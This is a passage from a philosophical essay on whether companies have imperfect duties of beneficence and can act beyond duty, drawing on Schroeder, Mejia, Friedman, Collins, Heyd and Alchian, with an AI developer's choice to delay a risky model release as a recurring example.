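He sets three criteria for any account of imperfect duties. Specification requires the account to identify exactly what the agent has to do, because an act is either required or not. Latitude requires the duty to relieve distant hunger to be less demanding than the duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond, and to leave some discretion. Imperfection requires the account to explain why people can often do more than such a duty requires, as they can with charity but not with repaying a debt, and why the extra has moral value.

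The first two criteria are hard to meet together. A duty to "give something" names no definite amount, while a duty to give 1,000 dollars to Oxfam leaves no choice. A list of acceptable options seems to meet both, but it would make nearly every duty imperfect, since even a borrower can choose to repay in cash or by cheque. Schroeder thinks the same difficulty arises for Kant's approach, because someone who has adopted the end of helping others still needs to know whether that end requires her to help this time.

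A group can have an exact duty even when its members' shares of that duty are inexact. Suppose society has a duty to feed all the hungry and rescue all drowning children. Megan and Nick pass a pond where two children are drowning. Megan rescues one and Nick walks on. Earlier versions of the group view, by Jonathan Cohen and Liam Murphy, gave each person a fixed share, which would permit Megan to leave the second child to drown. Schroeder finds this unacceptable and argues that a group with a duty needs a back-up plan for members who default, just as a driver who must get to the bank needs another route if the road is closed.

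At the pond, the only reasonable back-up plan is for Megan to save the second child, so she must do it. When people fail to give enough for famine relief, there are many reasonable back-up plans. Those who gave could give more, the government could tax everyone, or it could offer incentives to those who gave nothing. Until the group chooses, there is no fact about which plan it has. Megan need not give away most of her income, because some reasonable plans would not require her to, but the group must still feed everyone. If she gives more anyway, her extra gift has value because she is doing part of what others should have done.

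Schroeder notes that a company can have imperfect duties in the same way, as a member of a larger group. Imagine that six developers together owe the public a defence against some misuse of their models, which costs 60 million dollars. They agree to pay 10 million each, but one refuses. The other five could pay 12 million each, or they could ask the government to make the sixth pay. Since the second plan is also reasonable, none of the five has to pay the extra 2 million yet. But if what is missing is a test that only one developer can run before a dangerous model goes on sale, every reasonable plan requires that developer to run it. The five would still have a duty beyond paying their 10 million, because the group has not met its obligation. Schroeder thinks that members of such a group should help to organise it, so they would at least have to try to establish common rules.

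On this account, members have latitude when their group has not settled on a plan. But under Erskine's conditions, six developers with no way to settle on a plan cannot owe anything as a group, so they have no collective duty to which the account could apply. The account fits a state better, because a state can have a duty and a procedure for making decisions before it has decided who should do what.

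Schroeder does not claim to have shown that any group has a duty of beneficence. He concedes that if need alone creates the duty, individuals have it too, and they lose the protection that the group view was meant to give them. His proposal works better where a group has caused a problem or agreed to deal with it, and each member's contribution is too small to make that member responsible alone, as in his example of climate change. A leading AI developer differs because its model might cause serious harm without anyone else's contribution. The developer would then have duties of its own, and could not excuse itself by saying that the industry had yet to divide up the work.

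### What the duty covers

Kantian writers on business differ widely on what companies' imperfect duties require. The narrowest view is that they require only charitable giving. According to Robinson (2017), in *The Management Nexus of Imperfect Duty*, a 2012 paper by Ohreen and Petry treats the subject strictly as corporate philanthropy. Mejia (2021), in *Which Duties of Beneficence Should Agents Discharge on Behalf of Principals?*, counts them among writers who think that managers owe shareholders a reasonable return and should use some of the surplus to do good. He also criticises them for treating beneficence as optional on the grounds that it allows discretion. If the duty required only philanthropy, a developer could fulfil it by donating to a hospital while releasing an untested model.

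In his broader account, *Shareholder Theory and Kant's Duty of Beneficence* (2013), Samuel Mansell starts from the orthodox view that managers work for shareholders, but concludes that managers may still pursue the happiness of non-shareholders directly. As Mejia reports the argument, if shareholders have a duty to make other people's interests their end, those interests become part of the company's objective. Mansell adds that shareholders must hold managers to account for the moral consequences of what the firm does to outsiders. His account could cover a delay that protects users, and it makes investors partly responsible if nobody considers such a delay.

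Robinson extends managers' imperfect duties to good working relations, reasoned discussion with everyone who has a stake in the firm, and due diligence, which includes getting the knowledge needed for a decision. Unlike a contract, these duties have no point at which they are fulfilled. Safety testing fits this description well, because one could always run another test. But Robinson also counts marketing strategy and managing working capital as due diligence. Much of that is simply doing one's job, and a manager can do it well while considering only her employer's good.

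Garrath Williams, in *Kant Incorporated* (2025), approaches companies mainly through what Kant called right, the part of morality that law can enforce. Kant held that nobody may bind other people more than they can bind him in return. If I refuse to lend you my umbrella, you must leave it alone, but you can bind me in the same way with yours. Corporations threaten this equality because the people who run them exercise the corporation's legal powers without the liability that private individuals would face. Williams thinks that corporations can be valuable and justified, given safeguards, but that none should be a mere means to private ends. This requirement is a condition on having companies at all, not a duty of generosity. But it casts doubt on the idea that a company is simply its owners' instrument, and the best-known objection to corporate beneficence depends on that idea.

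### Other people's money

The economist Milton Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that an executive works for the company's owners and has a responsibility to run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible. As a private person, she can give her own income to any cause. But if she has a "social responsibility" as an executive, it must sometimes require her to act against her employers' interests, for example by cutting pollution more than the law requires or the company's interests justify. The money for this comes from shareholders through lower returns, customers through higher prices or employees through lower wages. They could have spent it on good causes themselves. Friedman concluded that she is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds, though nobody elected her to do this and she may have no special knowledge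 of the problem.

Friedman set limits on what managers may do for profit. They must respect society's basic rules, including those of "ethical custom" as well as law (quoted in DBx 2019, *Quotation of the Day*). His earlier formula, from 1962 and quoted by Elrick and Thies, also rules out deception and fraud. Friedman could therefore accept that the developer must keep a promise to finish its tests, or follow an established custom of testing. His objection applies when neither law nor custom settles the matter and a manager has to decide how much of the owners' money to give up, as is usually the case with imperfect duties.

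In reply, Mejia does not dispute that managers act for shareholders, but he relies on the old principle that whoever acts through another acts himself. Shareholders therefore may not have a manager do for them what it would be wrong for them to do themselves. The manager should ask what moral shareholders would want her to do, which may differ from what the actual shareholders want.

The answer depends on the kind of duty. Mejia separates two freedoms that people usually treat as one. Discretion is the freedom to decide whether to help on a particular occasion, and your own inclinations can count as a reason. Latitude, in his narrower sense, is the freedom to decide how, when and whom to help. You can have discretion without latitude. If a lost foreigner asks the way and you are the only passer-by who speaks his language, you may sometimes walk on, provided that you don't always do so. But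 if you help, you have to give him directions right then, because that is when he needs them.

| Duty | Example | Discretion? | Latitude? | Does it pass to the manager? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Giving to a good cause | Yes | Yes | Not unless shareholders agree |
| Costlier rescue, or help for a business partner | Giving a supplier with a flooded warehouse more time | Yes | Little | Yes, with discretion |
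| Rescue at small cost | Supplying blood after an earthquake | No | Little or none | Yes, without discretion |

Mejia agrees with Friedman about charity. Shareholders have different incomes and care about different causes, and a manager who gives on their behalf takes the choice away from them. They may have agreed to this, though, for instance by buying shares in a company that advertises its giving. But in the earthquake case, thousands of people will die without transfusions, and only a very profitable multinational can get blood to them, at little cost or risk to itself. No shareholder could do this with her dividend, so any moral shareholder would want the manager to do it.

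Restraint resembles the earthquake case in that only the company can act. An investor can spend her dividend on safety research, but she cannot use it to hold back a model that her company has released. Friedman's suggestion that owners do good with their own money therefore fails here.

Mejia's main real-world example is the drug company Merck, which developed Mectizan, a treatment for river blindness, when 85 million people were at risk. Merck found no government or agency willing to buy and distribute the drug, and decided to give it away. Mejia argues that if a duty of rescue removes discretion only when nobody else can help, Merck was free to choose whether to make and donate the drug itself, since other companies could have produced it with Merck's permission. But Merck was not free to keep the patent and do nothing, because only Merck could let others make the drug, and doing so would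 have cost it little.

Few of a developer's decisions will be as clear as the earthquake case. The sacrifice must be small, and 500 million dollars is 2.5 per cent of annual profit for a company that earns 20 billion a year but most of the profit for one that earns 600 million. The danger must be grave, and delaying the release must reduce it. If a rival is about to release an equivalent model, a developer that delays may give up the money and protect hardly anyone. Mejia's argument is strongest when a developer knows of a serious fault in its own model and can repair it cheaply. Friedman might say that custom already forbids releasing such a model, and then he and Mejia would agree about what the manager should do.

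Friedman's objection regains some force in the middle row of the table. Where a duty leaves discretion, one moral shareholder may want to help this time and another may not, and neither is wrong, but the manager has to choose for both. Mejia suggests that she could follow policies shareholders have approved, try to imagine what they would want, or favour help that also serves the company's strategy. He admits no method will suit everyone, and says that people who buy shares join a collective project whose decisions they will not always like. This is a reasonable answer when the sums are modest, but less so for a delay that costs most of a year's profit. Even if a manager sincerely wants to protect people, choosing delays because they suit the company's strategy will make her hard to distinguish from one who is merely prudent.

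Because Mejia derives the manager's duties from the shareholders', even Velasquez could accept his argument. It works against Friedman on Friedman's own terms, but it does not show that the company has a duty of its own. Mejia leaves room for duties from other sources, and the parity argument, if sound, would establish one. If the company has a duty to help, shareholders have no better claim to the money it needs to fulfil that duty than to the money it owes its creditors. Friedman would reject the premise, since he held that only people can have responsibilities. His objection is therefore strong against a manager who spends company money on her own causes, but it does not by itself show that a company has no imperfect duties.

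### What a developer could choose

If a developer has an imperfect duty to protect people from its technology, it has considerable choice about how to do so. It might delay a whole model for two months or four, or release it without the ability to imitate a stranger's voice. It might also release this model on time because money is short, and accept a longer delay for the next one. None of these decisions necessarily breaches the duty.

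A company must not decide never to give up a capability, however dangerous, because then it would not really have other people's safety as an end. But it could have that end without ever having had reason to give anything up. Schroeder remarks that a very poor person can have a charitable disposition even if she has never had money to give, and a developer whose models have all been harmless could be in the same position. A developer that released eight models on schedule, though each had raised serious concerns, would need a good explanation for each release.

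A developer's choices must also respond to the danger. Mejia says that even a charitable donor, who has discretion and latitude, must consider what people need and whether the help will work. A developer does not meet its duty by giving up a feature that nobody would have misused. But it does not always have to bear the largest cost itself. If two months of its own testing would be ruinous, it might still have to let outside researchers examine the model, just as Merck could have let others make the drug.

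A developer can decide in advance how to use this freedom, for instance by adopting an internal policy of testing every model for two months. Mejia points out that a definite plan does not turn an imperfect duty into a perfect one. The developer could shorten the tests to six weeks if it found a better way to protect people, unless it had promised its customers two months.

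## Can an organisation do more than its duty?

A company that has duties can meet or breach them, but it is less obvious that it can do more than they require. In 2015 General Motors paid each of its 48,000 union workers 9,000 dollars in profit sharing. This was 2,400 dollars more per worker than its union agreement required, or about 115 million dollars more in total. *A Qualified Account of Supererogation* (Tencati, Misani and Castaldo, 2020) treats the payment as one of five cases in which a company went beyond its duty. The payment exceeded what the contract required, but it went beyond the company's duty only if General Motors was free to keep the extra money. Some philosophers would add that the company must have meant to benefit the workers and must have given something up. All of these conditions are harder for an organisation to meet than for a person.

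### Impersonal institutions

David Heyd, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on supererogation, doubts that impersonal institutions can act beyond duty. He thinks such acts get part of their value from altruistic intention, because they express one person's concern for another. He also finds it hard to see how a government could sacrifice itself or its interests for someone else. Institutions also have functions to fulfil. A court, for example, exists to apply the law to everyone alike, so a judge who lets an offender off out of kindness may be failing in the court's duty rather than exceeding it.

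The point about function applies better to courts than to companies. A court must be impartial, but nobody thinks General Motors wronged Ford's workers by paying a bonus only to its own.

The point about intention depends on what counts as an intention. A relief charity has the good of other people as an end, in the functional sense, if it rejects a cheap programme because that programme would help fewer of them. If Heyd also requires feeling, the disagreement is again about consciousness. But the charity may not be doing more than its duty, because helping people is its job. Heyd mentions a similar doubt about firefighters, who are paid to risk their lives. A car company that helps strangers is more like a passer-by who runs into the fire, since helping them is not its job.

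People also ordinarily require more intention for praise than for blame. *Supererogation: Beyond Positive Deviance and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Daina Mazutis, 2014) cites experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which the chairman of a board says he does not care about the environment and approves a new programme because it will raise profits. When the programme also harmed the environment, people said he had harmed it intentionally and blamed him. When it also helped the environment, most said he had not helped it intentionally and deserved little praise. If people judge companies as they judge chairmen, they will give a company little credit for the good side effects of a profitable policy but may blame it for the bad ones.

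Mazutis nevertheless defends corporate supererogation. She applies the term to a firm's action, not to the firm as a whole or to the executive who made the decision. One can then say that the bonus went beyond duty without judging whether General Motors is a generous company. But this doesn't answer Heyd, because his condition concerns the intention behind the particular act.

In 2011, Justin Weinberg considered whether governments can do more than their duty. Governments put on celebrations, give grants to poets and preserve old buildings, though justice does not seem to require any of this. Heyd reads Weinberg as allowing that a few government acts may be supererogatory. But Weinberg also argues that most acts like these are wrong on a common view of government, which is roughly that a state may force people to pay only for what justice requires. On that view, a tax-funded street party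 is an abuse of power rather than a kindness. Weinberg expects many people to dislike this conclusion, but warns that rejecting the common view has its own problems.

Weinberg's difficulty is milder for companies. Friedman compared executives who spend on good causes to tax collectors, but investors can sell their shares far more easily than citizens can leave their country. A company is therefore more likely than a government to be able to help others beyond what it owes them without wronging the people who pay.

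### Can a duty cost an organisation too much?

Most people think that a person's duty to help others ends where it would demand too much of her. In *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* (2020), Stephanie Collins argues that a duty is never too demanding for an organisation itself, as distinct from the people in it. She holds this even for cases where it seems natural to say that too much is being asked. One is a small family-owned petrol station. Selling sustainable energy would be better for the climate, but the station's margins are slim, the change would be expensive, and another station would soon take its place. Another is a state that could give the vote to foreigners affected by its laws, but would weaken its own sense of political community by doing so.

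Collins first argues against the simplest proposal, that a duty is too demanding for an organisation when it is too demanding for its members. Imagine a campaign group whose only goal is justice and whose staff are worn out from working every evening and weekend. The duty to keep going may be too demanding for all of them, but the group has no other goal that the extra work could frustrate. The members' exhaustion may still cancel the group's duty, but Collins thinks it does so in the same way that harm to an outsider can. If my keeping a promise to a friend would cause you great suffering, that may release me from the promise without showing that the promise was too demanding for me.

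Calling the staff outsiders sounds odd, because the group acts through them and they impose the costs on themselves. Collins replies, following the philosopher Carol Rovane, by separating a person's life as a member of the group from her private life. As a member, the campaigner shares the group's aims and doesn't object to working towards them. She would also like her weekends back, but that wish belongs to her private life, which is not part of the group. Someone who doubts that people divide so neatly can still accept the main point, that losing a weekend is a loss to her and not to the group.

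Conversely, an organisation could have a complaint that none of its members shares, provided that its aims deserve protection. Suppose that all Swedes stopped minding the burden that extending the vote abroad would place on them. Sweden, as a state, might still aim to preserve its political community, and the reform would frustrate that aim.

Collins therefore considers an organisation's deepest preferences. These are long-held, underlie many of its other preferences, are among those it regards as most important, and are not immoral for some independent reason. Philosophers have defended individuals' freedom to pursue such preferences in several ways, and she tests whether three of these defences also apply to organisations.

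Garrett Cullity's defence starts from the duty to help other people with their projects. If I can easily put you in touch with a long-lost friend, I ought to do so. This duty presupposes that you may pursue the friendship, so by consistency I may pursue similar projects of my own. But few people think we have a duty to help a petrol company sell petrol for the company's own sake. Laws sometimes make technology companies share code, but the aim is to benefit society. An employer may owe its staff parental leave, which helps them with the project of raising children. Since an employer cannot have children, it gains no matching freedom from Cullity's argument.

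Liam Murphy argues that morality seems to ask for enormous sacrifices mainly because many people do nothing, and that it would be unfair to make those who have done their share do the rest. Collins answers that most philosophers who write about group agents think that only individuals matter for their own sake, so organisations have no claim to this kind of fairness. She allows that it may be wrong to hold two universities to different standards. But equal treatment can still be demanding, since a fair division of the work of limiting climate change might require every oil company to give up oil.

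Bernard Williams and Samuel Scheffler offer a defence that does not depend on what others do. Williams held that certain projects give a person a reason for living. Scheffler held that each person has her own point of view, from which she may give her concerns more weight than they have from an impartial one. The usual reply is that these ideas don't apply to companies, because companies have no experiences to protect. Collins does not use this reply, because neither Williams nor Scheffler relied on feelings. She argues instead that a company is not fully the author of its projects, because its founders gave it the procedure it uses to form them. Parents can influence a child but cannot install a decision procedure in her.

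This is the weakest step in Collins's argument, partly because of what she says later about companies' power to change. Nearly every organisation has rules for changing its rules. A company that has rewritten its procedures several times in a century, using the procedures it had at the time, has at least partly written them itself. Collins could answer that the founders began the series of changes. But people's characters also began with influences they did not choose, and we don't usually think less of their projects for that.

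If Collins is right, organisations can still plead inability. In her example, friends form a basketball team and decide everything by talking until they agree. They might eventually turn the team into a knitting circle, but not by tomorrow, so the team has no duty to knit blankets this week. Long-term inability is rare, because an organisation that cannot do something now can often take steps that will enable it to do so later, and it may have a duty to take them. Collins suggests that ExxonMobil's basic aim may be to supply energy rather than to sell oil, and cites its ventures into biofuels, wind and solar power as evidence that it could change. She even leaves open whether the mafia has a duty to abolish itself, because that depends on whether its procedures allow it to.

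Collins concludes that "we can ask an awful lot of collective agents". This is more demanding than the view she held with Lawford-Smith, that moral duties must not thwart a company's central aims. In the petrol station case, the family's livelihood counts and might release the station from a duty to change its business, but the station's own survival does not count.

Brian Berkey reached a similar conclusion in 2019 with a different argument. He was answering people who hope to keep morality undemanding by assigning duties about poverty and climate change to groups. He argues that they have no grounds for denying that a group must do whatever is impartially best. He rejects the objection that this would demand too much of the group's members in total, because he denies that complaints add up across people. Suppose a duty costs a company 500 million dollars and a million shareholders bear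 the cost equally. Each loses 500 dollars, so nobody can complain about losing 500 million. Berkey also denies that anyone can complain on behalf of the company itself, since it has no experiences.

Collins accepts much of this but questions Berkey's treatment of the members' separate complaints. She reports that he dismisses them because they are never in proportion to the good a group can do. That assumes duties can become more demanding when more is at stake. Others think there is a fixed limit below which no one can be required to fall, however much good it would do, and losing her home might push a shareholder below it. A company that wants to appeal to its own costs has to answer both Berkey's argument and Collins's, which have different weak points. Berkey's is weaker if organisations can be conscious, as Schwitzgebel thinks some may be, and Collins's is weaker if organisations can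 have projects of their own making.

### If cost never excuses

Collins does not discuss supererogation, but her conclusion seems to leave organisations little room for it. John Rawls, as Heyd quotes him in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that supererogatory acts would normally be duties "were it not for the loss or risk involved for the agent himself". Suppose that only this loss or risk makes such acts optional. If loss to an organisation never releases it from a duty, then most of the good things it does are already duties, and it has little or no room to go beyond them.

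This inference would change the verdict on General Motors. If its own loss did not excuse the company from giving, it may have owed the 115 million dollars to somebody, though not necessarily to its car workers. On Berkey's view, it should have spent the money wherever it would do most good, which was probably not on a bonus for people with jobs. The apparently generous bonus could therefore have been a breach of duty.

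Accounts that explain going beyond duty by the agent's freedom, rather than by what the agent would lose, do little to show that companies can do it. Joseph Raz held that people sometimes have permission to disregard even a conclusive reason for helping others. According to Heyd, this permission typically rests on the individual's freedom to pursue her own goals in life. An organisation has no such permission if its goals do not deserve protection for its own sake.

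One can avoid the inference by denying that acts beyond duty are duties from which somebody is exempt. Heyd denies this, and holds that a person needs no excuse for not doing them. But his explanation of their value relies on personal concern and altruistic choice, which he thinks institutions lack. Defenders of corporate supererogation who appeal to an exemption must therefore say what exempts a company that cannot plead its own costs, while those who appeal to the value of a free gift must show that a company can give one.

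### Companies that discouraged their own sales

Tencati and colleagues study voluntary responses to moral obligations from which a business is normally exempt. Zsolnai (2022) summarises their account in *Commentary on the identity and supererogatory actions of companies* as setting three conditions. The act must significantly benefit people other than the shareholders, there must be strong reasons against doing it, and it must have no clear business case.

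One of their cases is Coop, the largest retail chain in Italy. In 2010 it ran a campaign urging people, particularly its own customers, to buy less bottled water and drink tap water instead, because transporting the bottles harms the environment. Castaldo (2022), one of the three researchers, notes in the summary *Beyond good and evil* that Italians drank more bottled water per head than anyone else in Europe. Bottled water was also among Coop's most profitable products.

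The campaign seems to meet the first condition, since it promised less pollution and lower bills. Coop is a cooperative, so some of the customers who saved money were presumably also its owners, but the environmental benefits went well beyond them. The campaign also meets the second condition, because Coop stood to lose sales.

The absence of a clear business case is harder to interpret. Tencati and colleagues admit that such a campaign could improve a company's reputation, but point out that this benefit may never arrive or may be too small to cover the costs. Suppose the campaign costs Coop 4 million euros in profit and has an even chance of winning customer loyalty worth 6 million. On average, Coop loses a million. If the loyalty is worth 10 million, Coop gains a million on average, though it still has an even chance of losing 4 million. The benefit is uncertain in both cases, but in the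 second the campaign is a reasonable business gamble, like opening a shop in a doubtful location. Showing that a company gave something up therefore requires evidence that it expected to lose, not just that it was unsure of gaining. Bocconi University's *Against the Grain?* adds that Coop invited customers to turn to water purification instead. If Coop sold the equipment, it could expect to recover some of the loss.

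Even if Coop did expect to lose revenue, Collins's argument casts doubt on the claim that this exempted it from a duty to reduce the damage done by the goods it sells. If lost revenue does not excuse a company, the campaign was simply Coop's duty, and retailers who kept promoting bottled water without mentioning its effects were failing in theirs. This conclusion is not absurd, because Coop was profiting from the damage, and people usually have stronger duties about harm they contribute to than about harm they could merely prevent.

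On Black Friday in 2011, the clothing company Patagonia advertised its best-selling coat under the words "Don't Buy This Jacket" and asked customers to consume less. The outdoor retailer REI closed all 149 of its shops over Thanksgiving and Black Friday, one of the busiest shopping weekends of the year, and paid its staff to stay away. The carpet maker Interface, after decades of trying to eliminate its damage to the environment, set itself the further aim of improving the climate. REI's decision is perhaps the hardest to describe as a duty, since its staff had no evident claim to a paid holiday on those days. It is also among the less morally important cases, because nobody would have suffered much if the shops had opened.

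Castaldo separates these five from cases he calls unqualified, where a company gives freely and had no obligation to be excused from. His examples include the aid that the American hardware chain The Home Depot gave to communities after Hurricane Katrina, and Johnson & Johnson's recall of the painkiller Tylenol after the 1982 poisonings. Heyd also reports the recall as an example of corporate supererogation, because it cost the company a huge sum and neither its lawyers, its consumers nor the media thought it morally necessary.

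The recall is a poor example of an act beyond duty. Once Johnson & Johnson knew that capsules on sale might kill people, it surely had a duty to stop selling them. Nobody expected a recall, which shows that people expected little of companies. Mazutis contrasts the case with the outcry over Ford, which did not recall the Pinto when it knew that the fuel tank was defective. Ford was responsible for the defect, whereas a criminal had tampered with the Tylenol. This difference helps explain why people would have blamed Johnson & Johnson less for not recalling it, but it does not permit a company to leave a deadly product on the shelves.

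Zsolnai thinks that Tencati and colleagues do not explain why a company would act against its interests. He proposes that it does so to remain true to its identity. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton argue that people will accept material losses to act in keeping with their sense of who they are, and Zsolnai extends this to companies by analogy, as a hypothesis to test. On this account, Patagonia told people not to buy its jacket because it saw itself as a protector of the environment. Zsolnai compares such acts to what the young Kant called beautiful actions, which a person performs from inclination, unlike moral actions, which she performs from duty.

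A company with a stable identity might have some of what Heyd finds missing in institutions, because it can act for others from a settled disposition and not only by calculation. But such an identity does not show that the act was optional, since Zsolnai says that some companies' identities may require generosity. He also thinks generous companies can attract loyal customers and staff who will work for less, and a company that counts on these rewards has a business case for its generosity.

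*Exploring and Expanding Supererogatory Acts* (White, Samuel and Thomas, 2023) builds on Mazutis and on Tencati and colleagues, who think that the usual theories of corporate social responsibility cannot readily explain organisations' voluntary good deeds. They may be right, but an act that is hard to explain by profit can still be a duty, as when a company honours an unenforceable promise at a loss. Business researchers have written more about why companies do unprofitable things than about whether the companies had a duty to do them.

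### Grounds for an option

Collins's argument leaves open that an act could be optional for an organisation because of the losses to its members and owners, rather than its own loss. On her view, these losses can cancel a duty, just as harm to outsiders can. They need not also make the act wrong if the members agreed to some losses by joining, even if a company should not otherwise impose on its members a loss that morality could not demand of them.

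Suppose that a retailer has 100,000 members, that morality can require it to give strangers up to 40 euros of each member's money, and that each member agreed on joining that the board may give away up to 100 euros. The retailer then has a duty to give 4 million euros if strangers need it, and would wrong its members by giving more than 10 million. Giving an amount between these is optional, but better than giving only 4 million. A gift of 7 million euros therefore meets Archer's two conditions for being supererogatory.

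That description can be disputed. Benn explains optionality by the cost to the agent, whereas here it is explained by the cost to the members. It is also unclear who deserves the credit. If all the members vote to give up the full 100 euros, they seem to be the generous ones, and the company only carries out their wishes. If the board decides without a members' vote, it is giving away other people's money, though with their permission. The gift is most plausibly the company's own when it results from the company's procedures and policies and reflects no particular person's wish, as in the voting examples. If Berkey is right that agents may be morally required to do more when more is at stake, the limit of 40 euros will rise in an emergency, and the range between duty and wrongdoing may disappear when a gift would matter most.

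An organisation's limited mandate is a less promising reason to think it can do more than its duty. If its constitution really prevents it from doing something, it has no duty to do it, but it also cannot go beyond its duty by doing it. If the constitution permits the act without requiring it, the organisation needs some other reason not to act. Singer's art gallery could cite its donors' wishes and argue that the world needs galleries as well as famine relief. These are good reasons, but if they are strong enough, they show that giving the money to famine relief would be a mistake rather than admirable.

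A mandate does help to identify a more modest way to go beyond duty, by exceeding the requirements of a role. Heyd describes a nurse who brings a patient books from home. She does more than her job requires, but she is still acting as a nurse. Similarly, a gallery that stays open late for people who work during the day does more than people can expect of a gallery. That is worth praising, but the gallery may still have general moral duties that late opening does not satisfy.

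A better ground for treating further action as optional is that the organisation has already done its fair share. Collins rejects Murphy's appeal to fairness because doing a fair share might require an organisation to give up its most important aims. But even a very large share can have a limit, and action beyond that limit can be optional. Her other objection, that organisations do not deserve fairness for their own sake, is more serious. A company can partly answer it by pointing to the unfairness to its members. If one retailer pays for everyone's pollution, its workers and owners bear a burden that its rivals' workers and owners escape.

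Suppose four retailers contributed equally to a river's pollution and together owe 40 million euros for cleaning it up. Each pays 10 million, and the river meets every standard the public could demand. One of them then pays another 6 million to plant trees along the bank, though it has no special responsibility for the missing trees. Heyd observes that the goodness of an outcome does not by itself give any particular agent a duty to bring it about; the agent must also have some further relation to it. For Berkey, the retailer should instead spend the 6 million on whatever does most good. If duties need a closer connection to the outcome than Berkey requires, the trees are a plausible example of an organisation doing more than its duty.

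The matter is less clear when others have not done their part. Dale Dorsey, whose work Heyd describes, imagines a frail woman struggling with her luggage on a crowded station escalator. Somebody in the crowd ought to help, but no particular person is obliged to. Dorsey thinks the person who stops goes beyond duty, because few people are attentive enough to notice such things. A company could hardly use this explanation, since it can hire people to notice. It would do better to argue, as Schroeder does, that there are several reasonable ways to make up for those who default and no single one is yet required. A retailer that pays a defaulting rival's share before anyone has settled what to do may then be volunteering, which Heyd regards as one of the purest examples of supererogation.

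None of this helps a company that is the only one able to hold back a dangerous product, because nobody else can share the burden. Johnson & Johnson, for example, could not have recalled only a fair share of the poisoned capsules and left the rest on sale.

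## The realist argument and models of competition

A realist can accept the distinctions between duty, generosity and prudence and still argue that organisations act only from prudence. This view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, about motive, is that groups are more selfish than the people in them, so a company holds back only when it expects to benefit. The second, about selection, is that if a company gives up an advantage, whatever its motives, a rival that keeps the advantage will replace it. A company that gave up an advantage for unselfish reasons and went bankrupt as a result would be a counterexample to the first claim and evidence for the second.

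### Selfish groups

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made the classic argument about motive in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932). According to a summary published by the Carnegie Council, he held that individuals naturally feel sympathy and consideration for others, but groups and nations find this difficult or impossible. Niebuhr also saw that the virtues of members can make the group more selfish. A soldier who dies for his country is unselfish, but the country may use his sacrifice for selfish ends. Similarly, a manager's loyalty to her colleagues can make a company less generous than she is. She might give up her own bonus to protect strangers, yet refuse to delay a model because her colleagues would lose their jobs.

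Realists in international relations developed similar views about states. Hans Morgenthau, in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), held that statesmen pursue interest defined as power, and traced this to human nature. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), relied much less on human nature. He argued that a state that neglects its own security suffers for it, whatever its leaders want, because no government stands above states to protect them. Waltz modelled this argument on economists' accounts of firms in a market, and it is closer to the claim about selection than to the claim about motive.

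A group can be more selfish than its members and still give something up for outsiders, so Niebuhr's comparison does not establish that organisations act only from self-interest. Even Morgenthau thought that moral rules sometimes stop statesmen from doing things that would serve their country, such as killing foreign civilians in peacetime. Niebuhr also warned that nations use moral language to serve "national egoism" and to draw attention away from their leaders' real motives. A developer's announcement that it is delaying a model for humanity's sake is therefore weak evidence of its motives.

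### An explanation for everything

Critics of the claim about motive say that it is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation would count against it. If a developer announces a delay, the realist can say that it wanted a reputation for caution. If it delays quietly, the realist can say that it feared a leak or wanted to stop its safety staff from resigning, and if it loses money, that it miscalculated. General Motors' bonus and Coop's campaign against bottled water can be explained in the same way, because good conduct nearly always improves somebody's opinion of the company. Since the claim is compatible with anything a company does, it cannot predict how a company will act.

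*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) points out a related problem with the assumption that firms maximise profit. An executive who doesn't know the future has to choose between ranges of possible outcomes. Suppose that releasing a model now could bring anything from a loss of 1 billion dollars to a gain of 3 billion, while releasing it after two months of tests would bring a gain of between 500 million and 1 billion. Either choice could turn out to be more profitable, and an executive who cares only about profit might reasonably make either. If she chooses the tests, we therefore learn little about whether she cares about anything else.

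Realists can make their claim testable by saying in advance how much a reputation is worth. If a reputation for caution could bring the developer at most 100 million dollars, and it knowingly gives up 500 million while expecting no other return, reputation does not explain the delay. Realists can also predict patterns across many decisions, for instance that restraint will shrink when nobody is watching or when it becomes more expensive. These predictions may often be right. But a claim that can be tested in these ways is an ordinary generalisation about organisations, which could have exceptions.

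The clearest exceptions would be hard to find. A company that abandons a product in secret, expecting nobody to learn of it, gains no reputation by doing so, but researchers seldom hear of such cases. The public record therefore probably overrepresents restraint that reputation can explain.

Some realists might instead count anything an organisation aims at as its interest. A charity that shut down and gave its money to a better charity would then be acting from self-interest. On this definition, it is trivially true that organisations act only from self-interest, but this doesn't rule out a company aiming to protect strangers.

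People who believe in corporate conscience can also make their view impossible to disprove, by treating every delay as sincere and every hasty release as a lapse. Finding that a developer benefits from caution doesn't establish its motive, because it may expect customers to reward its caution and also be willing to wait without the reward. To know its motive, we would have to know what it would have done without the reward.

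### Selection without motives

Alchian's own answer to the problem of uncertainty was to stop asking what firms want. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where people will still be driving the next day, though none of the travellers planned anything. Similarly, firms in a market survive if they make profits and fail if they make losses, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

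This gives the realist a stronger argument, because it does not depend on knowing anyone's motives. A developer might sincerely want to protect the public, but if doing so loses money, the developer will eventually disappear, and the companies that remain will behave as though they cared only about profit. Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the economist's assumption that firms maximise profit.

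But Alchian's condition for survival is weaker than Friedman's assumption. A firm needs positive profits, not the largest possible profits, and it only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". If every developer spends two months on tests, the tests put none of them at a disadvantage. Restraint is a disadvantage only when a competitor is less restrained, so a law or custom that binds every developer removes the competitive pressure against it.

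Luck also makes survival weaker evidence of good policy. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years a dozen or so. Someone who met only these players might think they were very skilled. Similarly, the fact that a generous or ruthless company has lasted a century does not prove that its generosity or ruthlessness helped it survive. The economist Sidney Winter added that if a firm succeeds without knowing why, other firms cannot easily copy it.

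### How much slack

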